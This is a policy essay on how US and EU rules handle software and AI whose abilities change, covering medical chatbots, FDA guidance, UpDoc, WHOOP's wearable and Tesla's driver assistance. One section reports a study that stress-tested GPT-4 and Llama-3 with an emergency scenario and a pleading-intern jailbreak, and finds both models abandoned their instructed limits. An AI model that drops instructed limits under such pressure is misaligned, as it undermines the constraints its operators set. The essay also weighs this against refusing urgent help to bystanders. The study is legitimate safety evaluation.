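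Agents differ mainly in whether careful compliance can solve the problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* tells providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is realistic for a customer service agent that can look up orders, issue refunds up to a fixed amount and pass difficult cases to a person. Its provider can list those actions, test them and notice when someone adds another. The list has no obvious end for an agent that has a web browser and permission to write its own programs.

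Existing law can therefore probably cope with agents that have a defined job and a fixed set of tools. Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing about general-purpose agents, which are the most likely to end up doing high-risk work. It would help to require a new assessment whenever such an agent gains access to another system or permission to take a new kind of action, and the ARC framework already includes a similar suggestion for companies. A new permission is a cruder signal than a test of what the agent can do, but a company can simply look it up in its account settings.

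## Chatbots that give medical advice without being classed as medical devices

US law classifies medical software mainly by its declared purpose, much as EU law does with recruitment tools. If a company sells a chatbot as a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not treat it as a medical device. The chatbot may still give a diagnosis and recommend a drug when a user describes the symptoms of a stroke.

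### How software becomes a medical device

Federal law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software can meet this definition. But in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded from the definition some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care.

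The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the Act's four criteria. Software escapes the device definition only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
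3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that works only from text can usually meet the first two criteria. The third is harder to meet because the FDA considers a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction to be a directive. Urgent advice fails the fourth because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check it. A language model's non-urgent advice could also fail the fourth. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments for a doctor is a device because it does not provide the full clinical studies or identify those that best match the patient. The maker of a general-purpose model would find it difficult even to trace a recommendation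 to particular studies.

The exclusion covers only software for professionals. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk kinds.

Medical device rules apply only to products with a medical purpose. Most large language models carry a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice, and *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) gives this as the reason the FDA does not regulate them. A disclaimer is not decisive if the company's other conduct contradicts it. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a guide by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, warns that marketing still affects a product's regulatory risk, and FDA regulations also let the agency infer intended use from a product's design.

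The table shows how the declared purpose affects software that suggests antibiotics.

| Declared purpose | Status |
|---|---|
| General assistant with a notice against medical use | Not treated as a device |
| Gives doctors a list of suitable antibiotics and explains the basis | Not a device |
| Gives doctors one antibiotic because no other is clinically appropriate | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
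| Recommends an antibiotic directly to patients | A device |
| Alerts doctors to sepsis so that they can start treatment immediately | A device |

The law is strict about medical software made for patients, who are the users least able to judge medical advice. But a patient who asks a general chatbot for such advice is using a product that nobody has reviewed for that purpose.

### Telling a chatbot not to act as a device

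Weissman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could stay within the non-device limits when instructed to. They used May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. In the prompt, they described each model as a decision support tool used in a doctor's office and not authorised by the FDA, so it could only support a health professional's judgement, not replace or direct it. They also specified that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break these rules, especially in an emergency.

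The researchers wrote scenarios for five medical specialties. In each, they first asked a routine question about preventive care, then described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), acute stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they tried to get the model to break its rules (a "jailbreak") by posing as an intern who didn't know what to do and pleading for help. They ran each scenario five times because the models' answers vary, which gave 25 answers per model for each type of request. They also repeated the procedure with a longer prompt containing 48 examples of device and non-device software from the FDA's guidance.

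The table gives the share of final answers that were device-like.

| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

With the short prompt, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in four preventive care answers but quickly replaced the text with a refusal. The 48 examples did not change either model's overall rate of device-like answers in emergencies. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 gave fewer device-like answers with the examples than without them, but Llama-3 gave more than twice as many. GPT-4 gave a device-like answer to every emergency even without the jailbreak.

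Some of the advice suited only trained clinicians, such as giving intravenous antibiotics for sepsis, while some was what any bystander should do, such as giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own examples, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

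The researchers acknowledge that they judged the models on a task their makers did not intend, and against guidance that is not binding. They did not consider other relevant US law, tested only two models and two kinds of prompt, and did not study how such prompts would work in a real clinic. They did not report results without the instructions, so it is unclear whether the instructions had any effect.

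Testing the models on emergencies also made failure very likely. Under the FDA's guidance, almost any specific advice in an emergency is a device function, so a model could follow its instructions only by withholding help, for example by refusing to mention naloxone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prompts did not keep these models within the limits, but weak evidence that the models were dangerous.

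Both models are more than two years old, and chatbot makers have since changed their models and safety training, so the percentages should not be read as rates for current chatbots. A repeat on current models would be more informative if it included non-urgent treatment questions, where a model can be helpful without giving an order.

The 2024 preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* described the models' advice as "in violation of FDA's requirements". The published version's abstract drops that phrase. This correction was right because device-like output does not break device law if the product has no medical purpose.

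### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new text on 29 January with a minor correction. The main change concerns software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. The FDA still says such software fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

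Lawyers have described the status of software that gives a single recommendation differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that it can now be "non-device". Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* says that it is technically still a regulated product, which is closer to the FDA's text. The difference matters because the FDA can withdraw a promise not to enforce, but only Congress can change the exclusion. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Companies will therefore often have to decide for themselves whether their software qualifies.

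In the FDA's examples, software can predict a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test without oversight, but not the risk in the next 24 hours. It can also turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis, but it can't analyse the scan itself. The emergency answers in the Weissman study would still be device-like under these rules, while the FDA might now choose not to take enforcement action over a single recommendation for a patient with chronic back pain.

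The FDA also kept its concern about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Cooley objects that the only evidence the agency cites is a 2004 aeronautics paper. This is a fair criticism of the citation, but it doesn't show that doctors are immune to automation bias.

FDA Commissioner Martin Makary promoted the revision and called the agency's direction "deregulatory", according to the newsletter The Compliance Signal (2026). The revision gave critics of the 2022 guidance some of what they wanted. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says these critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. Before the revision, AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*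 warned that device status could keep useful tools out of electronic medical records, and that adding one AI function might even make an entire records system a device.

Morgan (2026) objects in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. The worry is reasonable for products that companies build for doctors on top of a language model. These products must still let doctors review the basis for a recommendation, but the company makes the initial judgement about whether its product does so.

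*Easing AI and Wearables Regulation Is a Risky Move* (2026), an opinion piece reposted on the blog Awesome Capital, raises a different objection. It describes a patient who arrives with an AI tool's "high risk" label on a phone, which has already influenced the decision before the doctor enters the room. The January revision did little to cause or fix this problem. As before, software that makes recommendations to patients is a device, and general chatbots with disclaimers are outside the rules.

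### Hospital software that may already need review

Uncertain classification also affects other medical software. In *Bridging the gap*, a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Corso, Kim and colleagues argue that health systems know some of the decision support software they use falls within FDA oversight, but that ambiguous rules and light enforcement let them carry on as before. The group is particularly concerned about high-risk software that shapes standard care.

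A widely used tool can perform poorly without anyone outside the company noticing. In an older example, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a large medical records company, after their hospital had begun using it, and found no published independent validation. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, the tool missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for thousands who did not. Epic disputed the findings. Under the current guidance, software that detects sepsis from patient records and raises an alarm counts as a device.

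Corso and colleagues propose that organisations publicly disclose the decision support software they use, that industry and the FDA hold structured discussions, and that the FDA update its guidance. Disclosure seems the most useful of these, because regulators can't question how a hospital classifies a tool they don't know about. It would help less with general chatbots, which a doctor can open in a browser without the hospital buying anything.

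### UpDoc's narrow clearance

One company, UpDoc, did seek FDA review. In June 2026, it announced that the agency had cleared what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Patients with type 2 diabetes talk to the app by voice or text and get instructions for adjusting their insulin.

The FDA's clearance letter of 23 December 2025 and the attached company summary (FDA, 2025) describe UpDoc more modestly, as a prescription "drug dose calculator" for adults. A health professional chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and the software calculates the next dose from the professional's plan. If the patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and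 tells them to seek medical attention.

Neither the letter nor FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. They refer to a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service". Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The clearance includes a plan for later changes, all of which must preserve the fixed dosing logic.

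UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It compared its product with d-Nav, an insulin dosing system whose users type in their readings. UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but no clinical trial. This is not unusual for medical AI. Borfitz (2026) reports in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* that the AI models in devices used for patient care have often never been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

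The public documents also give no error rate for readings that patients enter by voice. If the conversation software recorded 118 as 180, even a reliable calculator could recommend too much insulin. The plan's limits on dose changes would reduce the harm but not correct the reading. The FDA did review usability studies with patients and health professionals, and found that users could operate the product safely.

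UpDoc shows that a company can use a language model in a medical product without asking the FDA to approve everything the model might output, by keeping the most dangerous decision outside the model. This works for insulin because a doctor can write the dosing rules in advance, but it would not work for a chatbot that people consult about any symptom.

### Should behaviour or purpose decide?

UpDoc needed clearance to apply a doctor's own dosing plan, while GPT-4 recommended intravenous antibiotics without regulatory review because OpenAI had not declared a medical purpose. This difference is hard to defend if the aim is to review software that could harm patients.

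But a capable general chatbot can discuss almost any disease, so classifying software by its output alone would make nearly all such chatbots medical devices unless their makers trained them to refuse medical questions. Someone whose friend has stopped breathing after an overdose would be worse off with a chatbot that refuses. Weissman and colleagues note that cardiopulmonary resuscitation, naloxone and adrenaline injections are established ways for bystanders to save a life, yet specific advice to use them meets the criteria for a device. They want separate criteria for bystanders, who currently have no category of their own.

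Intended use also gives a reviewer something to test. The FDA could assess whether UpDoc's users can follow an insulin plan. It would be much harder to decide which patients, comparisons and pass marks would show that a chatbot is safe for "health questions". The First Amendment may also limit the regulation of some software, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018). A rule that covered a general chatbot because of what it tells people would probably be challenged on those grounds.

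Intended use is a weak basis for classification because it can depend on a disclaimer that users ignore. The review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that general-purpose models carry warnings against clinical use while the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. As a partial safeguard, the Cures Act lets the health secretary, after notice and comment, bring excluded software back under device law if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This power is based on the software's effects, but it only cancels the Act's exclusion, so it does not cover a chatbot that was never a device because it had no medical purpose.

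Weissman and colleagues suggest two new routes to authorisation. The first is a general authorisation for decision support that isn't tied to a particular disease or use. This fits language models better than the present system does, but the researchers admit that nobody knows the best way to assess safety, effectiveness and fairness across so many diseases and uses. The second is to authorise the firm instead of each product, which would avoid a new review for every use or update. However, a well-run company can still release a chatbot that gives bad advice, and the researchers say the guarantees of safety and effectiveness would be uncertain.

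Either route would need checks after release. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026) compares medical AI to doctors, whom authorities license and then re-evaluate throughout their careers. The comparison is useful, but a medical licence also depends on years of supervised practice, and chatbots have no settled equivalent.

Until such a system exists, the FDA should keep intended use as the basic test but treat a chatbot's behaviour as evidence of that use. If a company promotes its chatbot for health questions and tests show that it routinely gives individual diagnoses and treatment instructions, a disclaimer should carry little weight. A general chatbot that tells a bystander to give naloxone should not become a medical device for that reason alone.

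## A health feature added after launch: WHOOP and the FDA

WHOOP, which sells fitness wristbands by subscription, made users acknowledge that its new blood-pressure feature was not a medical device. In 2025, the FDA gave this disclaimer little weight and replied that the feature's design made it a medical device anyway. Eleven months later, after WHOOP had changed how the feature looked and the FDA had changed its policy, the agency let the company keep the feature.

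### From launch to closeout

In May 2025, WHOOP added Blood Pressure Insights to its established fitness service. The feature came with a new wristband, the Whoop MG, rather than as an update to wristbands people already owned. According to the technology site nextpit, the MG's extra sensors let it estimate blood pressure and take electrocardiogram (ECG) readings, which record the heart's rhythm. The FDA had cleared the ECG function but had not reviewed the blood-pressure one.

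Users first log three readings from an ordinary blood pressure cuff, according to WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights*. The software then estimates their blood pressure each morning from their heart rate and blood flow during sleep, and shows the estimate as a range with a midpoint. WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and says it checked the results against clinical readings.

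FDA officials met the company twice in May 2025 but did not persuade it that the feature needed authorisation. On 14 July the agency sent a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), accusing WHOOP of selling an unauthorised medical device and threatening seizure, an injunction or fines. Days earlier, the FDA had cleared the first wearable blood-pressure monitor, according to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025).

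WHOOP refused to disable the feature (Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025)). In September the FDA warned consumers about all such products (*Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025)). FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) observed that the FDA's stance was at odds with the views of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the agency and wanted every American to have a wearable within four years. On 6 January 2026 the FDA published a new policy that allowed some wellness products to estimate blood pressure, and on 17 June it closed the case.

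### Is a blood-pressure reading always medical?

In the warning letter, the FDA argued that a blood-pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the seller calls it. The agency had already cleared other monitors whose labels never mentioned diagnosis, and it thought WHOOP's feature served the same purpose. It also cited the feature's gauge, which used green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range, and a web page on which WHOOP promised "medical-grade" insights. The FDA thought the disclaimers clearly weren't working, since some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

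The FDA's most persuasive argument was about harm. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a person with a falsely normal reading may have no other reason to seek treatment. If a doctor then measures a high value, doctor and patient may both attribute it to nerves at the clinic and trust the wristband. The letter did not allege that WHOOP's estimates were wrong, and the company stressed that the FDA had not questioned their accuracy. That is a weak defence, because the purpose of a review is to establish a product's accuracy.

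WHOOP had a better legal argument. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes software for a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. *Blood Pressure Rising*, by three lawyers (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025), argues that the FDA has long classified such products by their sellers' claims. For example, the FDA has separate product codes for blood-oxygen monitors meant for sport or wellness, but the same monitor needs clearance if the seller intends it for hospitals. Low blood oxygen, like abnormal blood pressure, is associated with disease, and a false reading of either can be dangerous.

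Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, similarly argues that bathroom scales would be medical devices if an association with obesity were enough. But Karow, a medical technology consultant, criticizes WHOOP's conduct. The company left the disputed wording online while it argued with the FDA. It also sold the blood-pressure feature only in its top subscription tier, alongside functions the FDA had cleared, so customers could easily assume the agency had cleared this one too.

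The lawyers are right that "inherent association" is too broad a test. The FDA could have made a narrower case based on the gauge, the "medical-grade" claim and the customers with hypertension. It made a similar case in 2021 against Owlet, whose "smart sock" measured babies' pulse and blood oxygen and alerted parents when a reading left the "safe" zone. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* compares the two cases and notes that Owlet later obtained authorisation for several of its socks.

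### What the new wellness policy allows

According to *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026), the FDA finalised its general wellness policy in 2016 and revised it in 2019 to reflect the Cures Act. Under the policy, the agency does not examine whether a low-risk wellness product is a device or whether it meets the device rules. The policy is broader than the Act's exclusion, which covers only software, but its protection is less secure because it is a promise not to enforce the rules.

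The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) extends the policy to non-invasive sensors that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose. The maker must intend the readings only for wellness and must not offer the product as a substitute for an authorised device or as a guide to treatment. If the values look like those doctors use, the maker must have validated them. One of the FDA's examples is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, which is very similar to WHOOP's product.

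The table compares the warning letter with the new policy, including what officials added at a public FDA briefing in February 2026.

| Aspect of the product | Warning letter, July 2025 | Policy from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily blood-pressure estimate | Makes the product a device | Allowed for wellness if the maker has validated the values |
| "Medical-grade" claim | Evidence of what the company was offering | Rules the product out |
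| Coloured gauge | Evidence of a diagnostic purpose | No general rule on displays, but notifications should not use colours to mark a reading as abnormal |
| Danger of a false reading | Means the product is not low-risk | Does not prevent a validated, non-invasive wristband from being low-risk |

Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) says that the update "departs from" the agency's position in 2025. This is more accurate than the description officials gave at the briefing, where they called the update a clarification that left the policy's basic tenets unchanged. In July 2025, the FDA wrote that estimating blood pressure was "not a low-risk function". Six months later, it gave a wristband that estimates blood pressure as an example of a low-risk product, without citing new evidence about false readings.

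The validation requirement is also fairly weak. At the briefing, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said there are no specific requirements for validation and makers can do the testing themselves. They do not have to publish the results, although the FDA may ask for a summary. The product's category therefore depends partly on accuracy that the company itself measures, and nobody has to check the result before the product goes on sale.

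Wording matters a great deal under the policy. Doctors commonly treat a resting heart rate above 100 beats per minute as tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. A wellness product may notify users at exactly that threshold if it does not display the number or name the condition. It can tell them that their heart rate has been high and that they should see a doctor if this is unexpected, even though a medical alarm could do the same calculation and prompt the same visit.

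### What WHOOP changed

The FDA's closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), refers to changes in the feature and its labelling but does not list them. A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think it was classifying blood pressure clinically. WHOOP told Fierce Biotech that its changes were "purely visual". In January, Karow found that WHOOP no longer called the feature medical or clinical grade but did not seem to have altered the interface, so the new dial probably came later.

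Neither WHOOP nor the FDA reported any change to the sensors or to how the software estimates blood pressure. If there was no such change, an accuracy test would have given the same result for both versions of the feature. A capability-based trigger would then have treated them alike, although the FDA threatened action over one and accepted the other.

In the closeout letter, the FDA says it "does not intend to enforce" the device rules against the feature "as modified", but it did not decide that the feature is not a device. The letter also does not cover WHOOP's other features or later changes to this one. Other companies would do better to rely on the January policy, which applies to them directly, although the trade publication SGI Europe says the letter sets a precedent.

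WHOOP's Australian website calls the feature a beta version and warns that updates may affect users' trends. If the company updates the US version, it will have to decide for itself whether the feature still fits the policy. The FDA gave WHOOP a contact for questions about future modifications but did not require it to report them.

### Did WHOOP game the rules?

The case partly resembles the "avoision" that Yew and colleagues describe, since WHOOP kept the function and removed some of the signs that it was medical. But it is poor evidence of gaming. WHOOP told the FDA what the feature did and openly defended its classification with a legal argument that outside lawyers also made.

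The FDA also changed its policy, and WHOOP needed both that change and its own modifications to keep the feature without a review. The modified feature still estimates blood pressure, so it would have failed the FDA's July 2025 test. The January 2026 policy would not have been enough on its own, because WHOOP had advertised the original version as medical-grade.

WHOOP may have helped bring about the new policy. Karow reports that the company bypassed the FDA and appealed to Kennedy, and had not expected this to work. The timing suggests the appeal had some effect, but the FDA had other reasons to act. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* links the update to advances in wearables and growing uncertainty about the rules. On the same day, the FDA also relaxed its guidance on decision-support software for doctors, which suggests a wider change of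 policy.

The outcome creates a bad incentive, whatever WHOOP intended. The company sold an unauthorised feature throughout the dispute and ended up without a review, while makers of cleared monitors had paid for one. Clearance still has commercial value, because a company can make medical claims only for an authorised product. But a company that wants to sell readings and leave customers to interpret them now has less reason to seek clearance.

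### Planning updates in advance

A company that accepts that its product is a medical device can change it in a more orderly way. Normally, the company needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device.

The FDA recommends that a plan for AI software have three parts. Suppose a company had clearance for a blood-pressure wristband and wanted to retrain its model every year on new cuff readings from users. Its plan might look like this:

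- **Description of modifications:** The company will retrain the model on new readings. It will not change the sensor, the type of output or the intended users.
- **Modification protocol:** The company will test each new version on people whose data it did not use in training. It will release the version only if the average error stays below a fixed limit, both overall and in each age group. Otherwise it will keep the old one.
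- **Impact assessment:** Retraining could improve the average result but make estimates worse for a small group, such as people over 80. The company explains how its tests would detect this, and considers the combined effect of all the planned changes.

This is close to a capability-based trigger, because whether the company may release an update depends on the test results. The FDA also sees the pass mark before the company knows how its new model will perform, which makes it harder for the company to choose a convenient test afterwards.

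A predetermined change control plan covers specified changes to an FDA-authorised device, and these generally have to stay within the device's intended use. WHOOP could not have used a plan for its ECG function to add blood-pressure estimates, so a plan would not have settled the dispute. Plans also suit narrow products, such as UpDoc's insulin app, better than general chatbots, which fine-tuning may change in ways nobody thought to test.

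### The EU version: Article 43(4)

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial conformity assessment. CERRE adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Planned updates to other systems can also avoid a new assessment, since only unforeseen changes count as substantial.

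The main difference is who approves the plan. In the US, the FDA does. In the EU, an outside body normally checks higher-risk medical software, but the provider of a recruitment tool carries out its own conformity assessment and so approves its own list of future changes.

The AI Act is also less specific about what a plan must contain. In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a CV-ranking tool replaces its general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. A vendor might try to cover such a change in its initial assessment by writing that it "may upgrade the language model from time to time", which identifies the change but doesn't limit its effects. The Commission should require plans to include test methods and pass marks, as the FDA's approach does.

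CERRE wants the AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, and points to existing EU guidance on medical software as a model. Because many small updates can together change a system substantially, it also suggests a periodic check of their combined effect, though it acknowledges the extra cost. A cheaper check would compare each update with the system that was originally assessed as well as with the previous release. Otherwise, ten updates that each add half a percentage point to the error rate could all pass while the total rises by five points.

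A new assessment may also be less work than it sounds. According to CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules lets a company reuse tests and documents for anything the modification did not affect. This weakens the argument for defining "substantial" very narrowly.

### An approved update that affects other systems

A good plan can still leave out effects outside the product. In CERRE's example of the hospital with four linked AI systems, System A estimates patients' risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation, and its vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance.

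Here is a hypothetical example of how this could harm a patient. Suppose A labels patients high-risk if their estimated risk is at least 10%. The old version overestimated risk for older people and gave a 78-year-old patient 12%. The new version gives the same patient 8%, which is correct.

| System | Before A's update | After A's update |
|---|---|---|
| A: risk before surgery | 12%, high-risk | 8%, low-risk |
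| B: advice on anaesthetic doses | More cautious | Less cautious |
| C: alarms on the ward | Tight limits, so small changes raise an alarm | Looser limits, to avoid false alarms |
| D: beds and discharge | Uses C's estimate for a closely watched patient | Uses C's estimate under untested conditions |

System A has improved and passes every test in its plan. But C's vendor validated the looser alarm limits on patients the old version of A had labelled low-risk, and few of them were like this 78-year-old. If older patients show smaller changes in their vital signs before they deteriorate, C may now raise the alarm too late. B has a similar problem because its vendor tested its less cautious advice on a different group of patients.

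None of the vendors has clearly broken a rule. A's vendor followed its plan, and the others changed nothing. CERRE finds that the AI Act largely does not address how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications, so C's vendor might not know that A had changed.

The hospital could find the problem before the update goes live by running past patients' records through both versions of A, feeding the results into C, and comparing when C would have raised an alarm. This would be much cheaper than four new conformity assessments. A's vendor could not easily do this alone, because it may not know which other products use its score. The hospital connected those products, so it should be responsible for arranging the test. A's vendor should have to give the hospital enough notice to do so, even for updates that a regulator has approved in advance.

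## Driver assistance extended by software updates: Tesla in California

In 2020, Tesla extended its driver assistance software from highways to city streets. Unlike the FDA with an authorised medical device, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had no approved version to compare the update with. The state requires permits for autonomous vehicles, and Tesla declared that its cars were not autonomous. The DMV accepted this, announced in 2022 that it was reconsidering, and does not appear to have published a conclusion.

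### Who has to watch the road

California uses the levels of driving automation defined in J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International, and four of those levels are relevant here.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong | Autonomous under California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, at all times | The driver, without waiting for a warning | No |
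| 3 | The system, in certain conditions | The driver, when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | The system, in certain conditions | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop | Yes |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system | Yes |

Since 2018, California's rules have applied the term "autonomous vehicle" only to Levels 3, 4 and 5, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. A company that tests such a vehicle needs a permit and has to send the DMV reports, but these requirements don't apply to a company that sells a Level 2 system.

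The levels describe how the maker has divided the work between the system and the person, not how well the car drives. Two cars might make the same left turn across traffic, one as a Level 2 product and the other as a Level 4 prototype with a test driver ready to take the wheel, and a passenger could not tell the difference. California's trigger therefore depends largely on the system's intended purpose, and a maker can improve its software for years without changing the level it declares.

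The old testing rules made it harder to distinguish autonomous test vehicles from cars with driver assistance. Their wording, shown alongside the new text in the California DMV's draft *Express Terms* (2025), defined an autonomous test vehicle as one that performs the driving task but needs a person to supervise it continuously. The same rules excluded driver assistance systems that could not perform the task without constant control or active monitoring. A car that needed constant supervision could fit either description, depending on whether it was judged by what it was meant to do or by what it could already do safely.

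### What Tesla told the DMV

In October 2020, Tesla released "Autosteer on City Streets" to a small group of employees and customers. NHTSA (2021), the federal road safety regulator, noted in a letter to Tesla that the company also called the feature "Full Self-Driving" (FSD).

In its letters to the DMV, Tesla claimed much less for the software than that name suggests. In November 2020, according to extracts on the blog Pixel Envy, the company listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In December it wrote that it did not expect improvements that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task. In a passage quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla said the final release would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature.

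Besides reviewing these letters, the DMV watched demonstrations and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, before concluding that the feature was Level 2. Hawkins reports in *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos* that officials at a demonstration in November 2020 found that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own".

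The California DMV (2021) later released its notes of a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had been predicting Level 5 by the end of the year. Tesla's CJ Moore told the officials that Musk's prediction did not match "engineering reality", and that reaching a higher level would take roughly one or two million miles per driver intervention. The cars in the pilot had driven a total of about 153,000 miles, so even with no interventions they could not have shown that the software met this standard.

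The officials also asked how Tesla would notice if an update moved the software up a level. Tesla replied that its staff drove every version before release and would know well in advance if performance was approaching Level 3. In a follow-up letter in April, the DMV recorded Tesla's commitment to seek permits if it developed features "characterized as SAE level 3 or higher", which in practice left Tesla to decide when the DMV should review the software again.

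### The review that began in 2022

The DMV changed its approach after pressure from the state legislature. In December 2021, State Senator Lena Gonzalez asked the agency for its assessment of the trials (*Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing*, 2021). She had seen videos in which drivers seemed to avoid collisions only by acting quickly, though she did not know whether the videos were authentic.

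DMV director Steve Gordon replied in January 2022 that the agency had told Tesla it was revisiting its decision. He cited recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of other experts. He wrote that the DMV would make sure Tesla had the right permits if the feature's capabilities met the definition of an autonomous vehicle. This approach was closer to a capability-based trigger than the April 2021 arrangement, because the evidence could come from outside the company.

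In May 2022, the DMV told the Los Angeles Times that the review was still under way. The newspaper's *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022) also quotes Steven Shladover, a research engineer in the Berkeley group whose work the DMV had cited to defend its position. He said the group had given technical advice and were "not legal experts". In his view, Tesla had made clear that its design intent was autonomous driving.

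Tesla demonstrated the software again on 26 October 2022 to an audience that included the highway patrol, a state transport official and three outside advisers (InsideEVs' *Tesla Gave FSD Beta Demo To California DMV*). The DMV does not seem to have announced what it decided, and Tesla continued to offer the software as driver assistance.

### New abilities and missing reports

The largest change came with the original city-street release. Tesla's "Navigate on Autopilot" feature had not covered surface streets. With the new software, which owners could download over wifi, a driver could choose a destination and let the car follow a route through town, respond to stop signs and traffic lights, and turn at junctions. The declared level stayed the same because the driver still had to supervise.

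The pilot had 824 cars in March 2021, 753 of them driven by employees. By February 2023, FSD Beta was in 362,758 vehicles, and Tesla recalled all of them because the software "may cause crashes", Fortune (2023) reported. NHTSA's examples included driving straight on from a turn-only lane and failing to stop completely at stop signs. The recall shows that software labelled Level 2 was still subject to federal oversight, but the recall came more than two years after the first release.

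If California had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to report every crash on public roads, including those under manual control, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). It would also have had to report autonomous miles and "disengagements" (times when the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety) each year. Tesla had 32 vehicles registered with the DMV for testing, but Hawkins notes that it routinely reported few or no autonomous miles for them.

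Tesla collected some of this information. It told the DMV in March 2021 that it tracked failures and deactivations, which Moore himself called "disengagements", and that it used video of them to improve the software. The state had no right under its permit rules to receive those records.

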